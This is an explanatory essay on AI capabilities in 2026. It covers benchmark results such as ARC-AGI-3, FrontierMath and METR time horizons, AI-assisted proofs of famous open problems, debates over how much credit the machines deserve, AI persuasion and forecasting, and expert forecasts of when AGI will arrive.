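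ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September with the standard test set-up and 99.9% with another. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other also preserves its hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long conversations. A model that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the human player would score about 63%, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that Astra failed a third of the levels.

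In July, OpenAI had blamed the standard set-up for the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that settings available to every customer are fair but software built for the test is not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Results from Opus 4.6 support that distinction. With software that people had written by hand, the model scored 97.1% on a game they already knew and zero on an unfamiliar one.

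The standard set-up is better for comparing models, because they all play under the same conditions. The higher score seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize also found that Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a machine can learn a small, unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person can. However, the human players were beginners, and the games are far simpler than most jobs.

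### Mathematics problems and long tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, which runs the test, launched it in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the set saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to show differences between the best models, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!").

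The closest human comparison comes from a contest that Epoch AI held in 2025, using easier FrontierMath problems. Eight teams of mathematicians and strong students had four and a half hours and could search the internet. The average team solved about 19%, and all eight teams together solved about 35%. Specialists with weeks to work would surely do better, but hardly any could do so in every branch of mathematics the test covers.

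METR, a research group that tests AI systems, instead measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By METR's figures, this "time horizon" was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

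METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the true horizon could be much longer. But a model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. METR's tasks also have clear measures of success, which a lot of professional work lacks.

### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems went beyond exam problems, which have known answers, and proved statements that nobody had been able to prove. Many of these proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

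The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

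1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully.
2. Dozens of people ran Alpöge's code and got no errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) ("Lean community certifies proof of the Riemann hypothesis"). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing isn't a sign that it doubts the proof.

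OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the institute's prize problems on 8 September. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) says that an internal system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The proof covers a fluid pushed by an outside force, which the official statement of the problem allows.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean version of that proof doesn't match the written one. In some places the written proof claims a stronger intermediate result than the Lean code proves, and in others it uses a different argument. To show how this can happen, they gave Astra a faulty school-level proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x +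 1). Asked to translate it into Lean, Astra produced a correct proof instead, so the Lean code showed that the theorem was true even though the original argument was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So by late 2026 readers had good reason to accept the theorem but less reason to trust the paper explaining it.

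A third prize problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. It asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and a proof that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part in October. Five physicists reviewed the claim and accepted it in November, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The second part is still open.

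In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that their review also found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. No proof checker could have caught this, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, but people had to decide whether it proved the right thing. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

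Other claims had less support. OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain problems can't be solved quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI asked a group including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis to examine the result. According to a preprint of 24 November, an OpenAI model found exactly how fast large matrices can be multiplied. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the published Lean code covers only part of that result.

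### How much of the work the machines did

A correct proof doesn't necessarily show that a machine is a better mathematician than a person. Alpöge describes his work with Claude as a collaboration. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces part of his announcement, in which he says he set the task of combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then found the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude made dozens of suggestions that amazed him and "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports him saying that he is presenting the argument before he has mastered the mathematics around it. By his account, a leading mathematician chose the direction and the machine did much of the work that he couldn't.

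ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, while OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between groups of agents. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, they would have put in 880,000 hours, as many as one person works in 440 years. This looks more like what Bostrom called collective superintelligence than like a single mind that outthinks every mathematician.

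Nobody has ever set thousands of expert mathematicians to work on one problem, so it is hard to say whether these systems outdid what such a group could achieve. OpenAI's proof of the Yang–Mills result builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint he suspects that "if there had been ten Balabans", they would have finished it by the 1990s. On this view, mathematics had too few people with the right skill and patience, a shortage that copying a program can fix.

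Results that OpenAI published in October needed much less effort. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave one model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of results. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The model seems to have made progress on roughly one problem in ten, although a group can cover more than one problem.

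Companies choose which successes to announce, so a test is fairer if the problems are set in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI models this way on 68 unsolved problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom picked the problems from a list of 652 for their interest and difficulty. The models worked without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem, and had to write their proofs in Lean. Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

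This result shows that AI can't solve open problems on demand, but it isn't evidence that people are better at them. No one had solved any of the 68 open problems before, and $300 would pay for only a few hours of a mathematician's time. The budget was also small compared with that of the Navier–Stokes effort, which used a more capable model than Astra.

Credit is harder to assign in laboratory science. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something new, but the case is poor evidence that it can make discoveries alone.

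Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested independent research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. A different company's model gave a similar result on one of the questions. Two cases are too few to measure a success rate, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. But the study suggests that carrying out experiments and producing research worth publishing are separate abilities, and that the models of mid-2026 were much better at the first.

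Machines had shown the same strength in software. Genewein and colleagues mention a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The job is large, but people can check whether the new program behaves like the old one.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they did not expect AI to outperform trained people by a meaningful margin at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that people are already near the limit of what is possible at these tasks, because the world is too unpredictable and other people are too hard to persuade. If AI clearly outperformed people at these tasks, that would count against their general view that superhuman ability can make little difference.

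In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their prediction still holds as worded, because many donors are glad they gave, so donating to a good cause isn't acting against one's own interests. But a threefold advantage over professionals is large, and it would still undermine the idea that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be. However, the study is a preprint, and canvassers may have a different effect on a doorstep than in an experiment, since being physically present could help.

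An AI system has since won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In this public forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for real events and score points for accuracy. The win is weaker evidence than the persuasion study, because winning any one tournament takes some luck as well as skill. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was also mainly about teams of trained people with simple software, who are usually more accurate than individuals. A machine would have to beat such teams over many tournaments to refute the prediction.

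### Two explanations of uneven ability

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told NDTV that AI abilities are "spiky". He thinks machines are already superintelligent at mathematics in many ways but can still lack common sense.

The best models also have different strengths. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index with separate scores for some subjects. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra has the highest overall score, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scores 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

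Even within mathematics, machines are much better at finding proofs than at the rest of the work. Douglas and colleagues say that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof doesn't properly credit the earlier research it depends on. The preprint on matrix multiplication seems to contain an answer to a different question, open since the early 1970s, as a step in a longer argument. OpenAI didn't present the answer as a discovery, but two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the paper. Specialists have yet to confirm it.

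Many mathematicians consider explanation the main purpose of a proof. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the top honours in mathematics, signed an open letter against the way AI companies were treating their subject, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Terence Tao, who has won the medal, compares using AI to solve problems with having a machine lift weights for you at the gym. The objection is partly to the companies' choices, because a model might explain its proofs better if they trained it to.

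One explanation of the unevenness is that these weaknesses are temporary, and that developers will fix them one by one until machines are better than people at nearly everything. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around what machines couldn't do, support this explanation. The best score rose from below 1% to 99.9% in under six months. In thezvi's article, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test".

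The other explanation is that machines become excellent at whatever developers can train them to practise, and seem general only because developers have trained them on so much. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic built after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, scored 30.2% on that benchmark in July, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game built from common rules, but it did worse than the model it replaced in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

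Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. Witness is also one person's benchmark. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. Both explanations could be partly true if training on puzzles improves reasoning in general but helps most on similar puzzles.

Researchers could decide between the explanations by repeatedly making new kinds of tests and recording how well models do on their first attempt, before developers can prepare for them. If machines have a general ability with a few gaps, their first scores should rise from one test to the next. If their ability is narrower, scores on each new test should start near zero and rise only after its format becomes public. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started near zero, even though models had already done well on its predecessors. This favours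 the second explanation, but a single new test can't settle the matter, and the scorers' squared formula made early attempts look especially bad.

Machines with the narrower kind of ability could still surpass people in most fields. The exceptions would be work that developers can't easily score, which may include producing research worth publishing.

### What experts expect

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI, which it defined as AI that is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate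 predictions.

The median date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Half of the remaining 80% is 40%, so the two figures together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

Answers also depend heavily on wording. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and told them to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that could do every occupation, which should amount to nearly the same thing, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

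Both surveys came before the proofs of autumn 2026, which surprised forecasters. Yudkowsky says that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. Experts may therefore be underestimating how fast machines improve at work that a computer can check. The institute's definition also covers teaching, management and negotiation, and a proof in number theory is much weaker evidence about when machines will surpass people at those.
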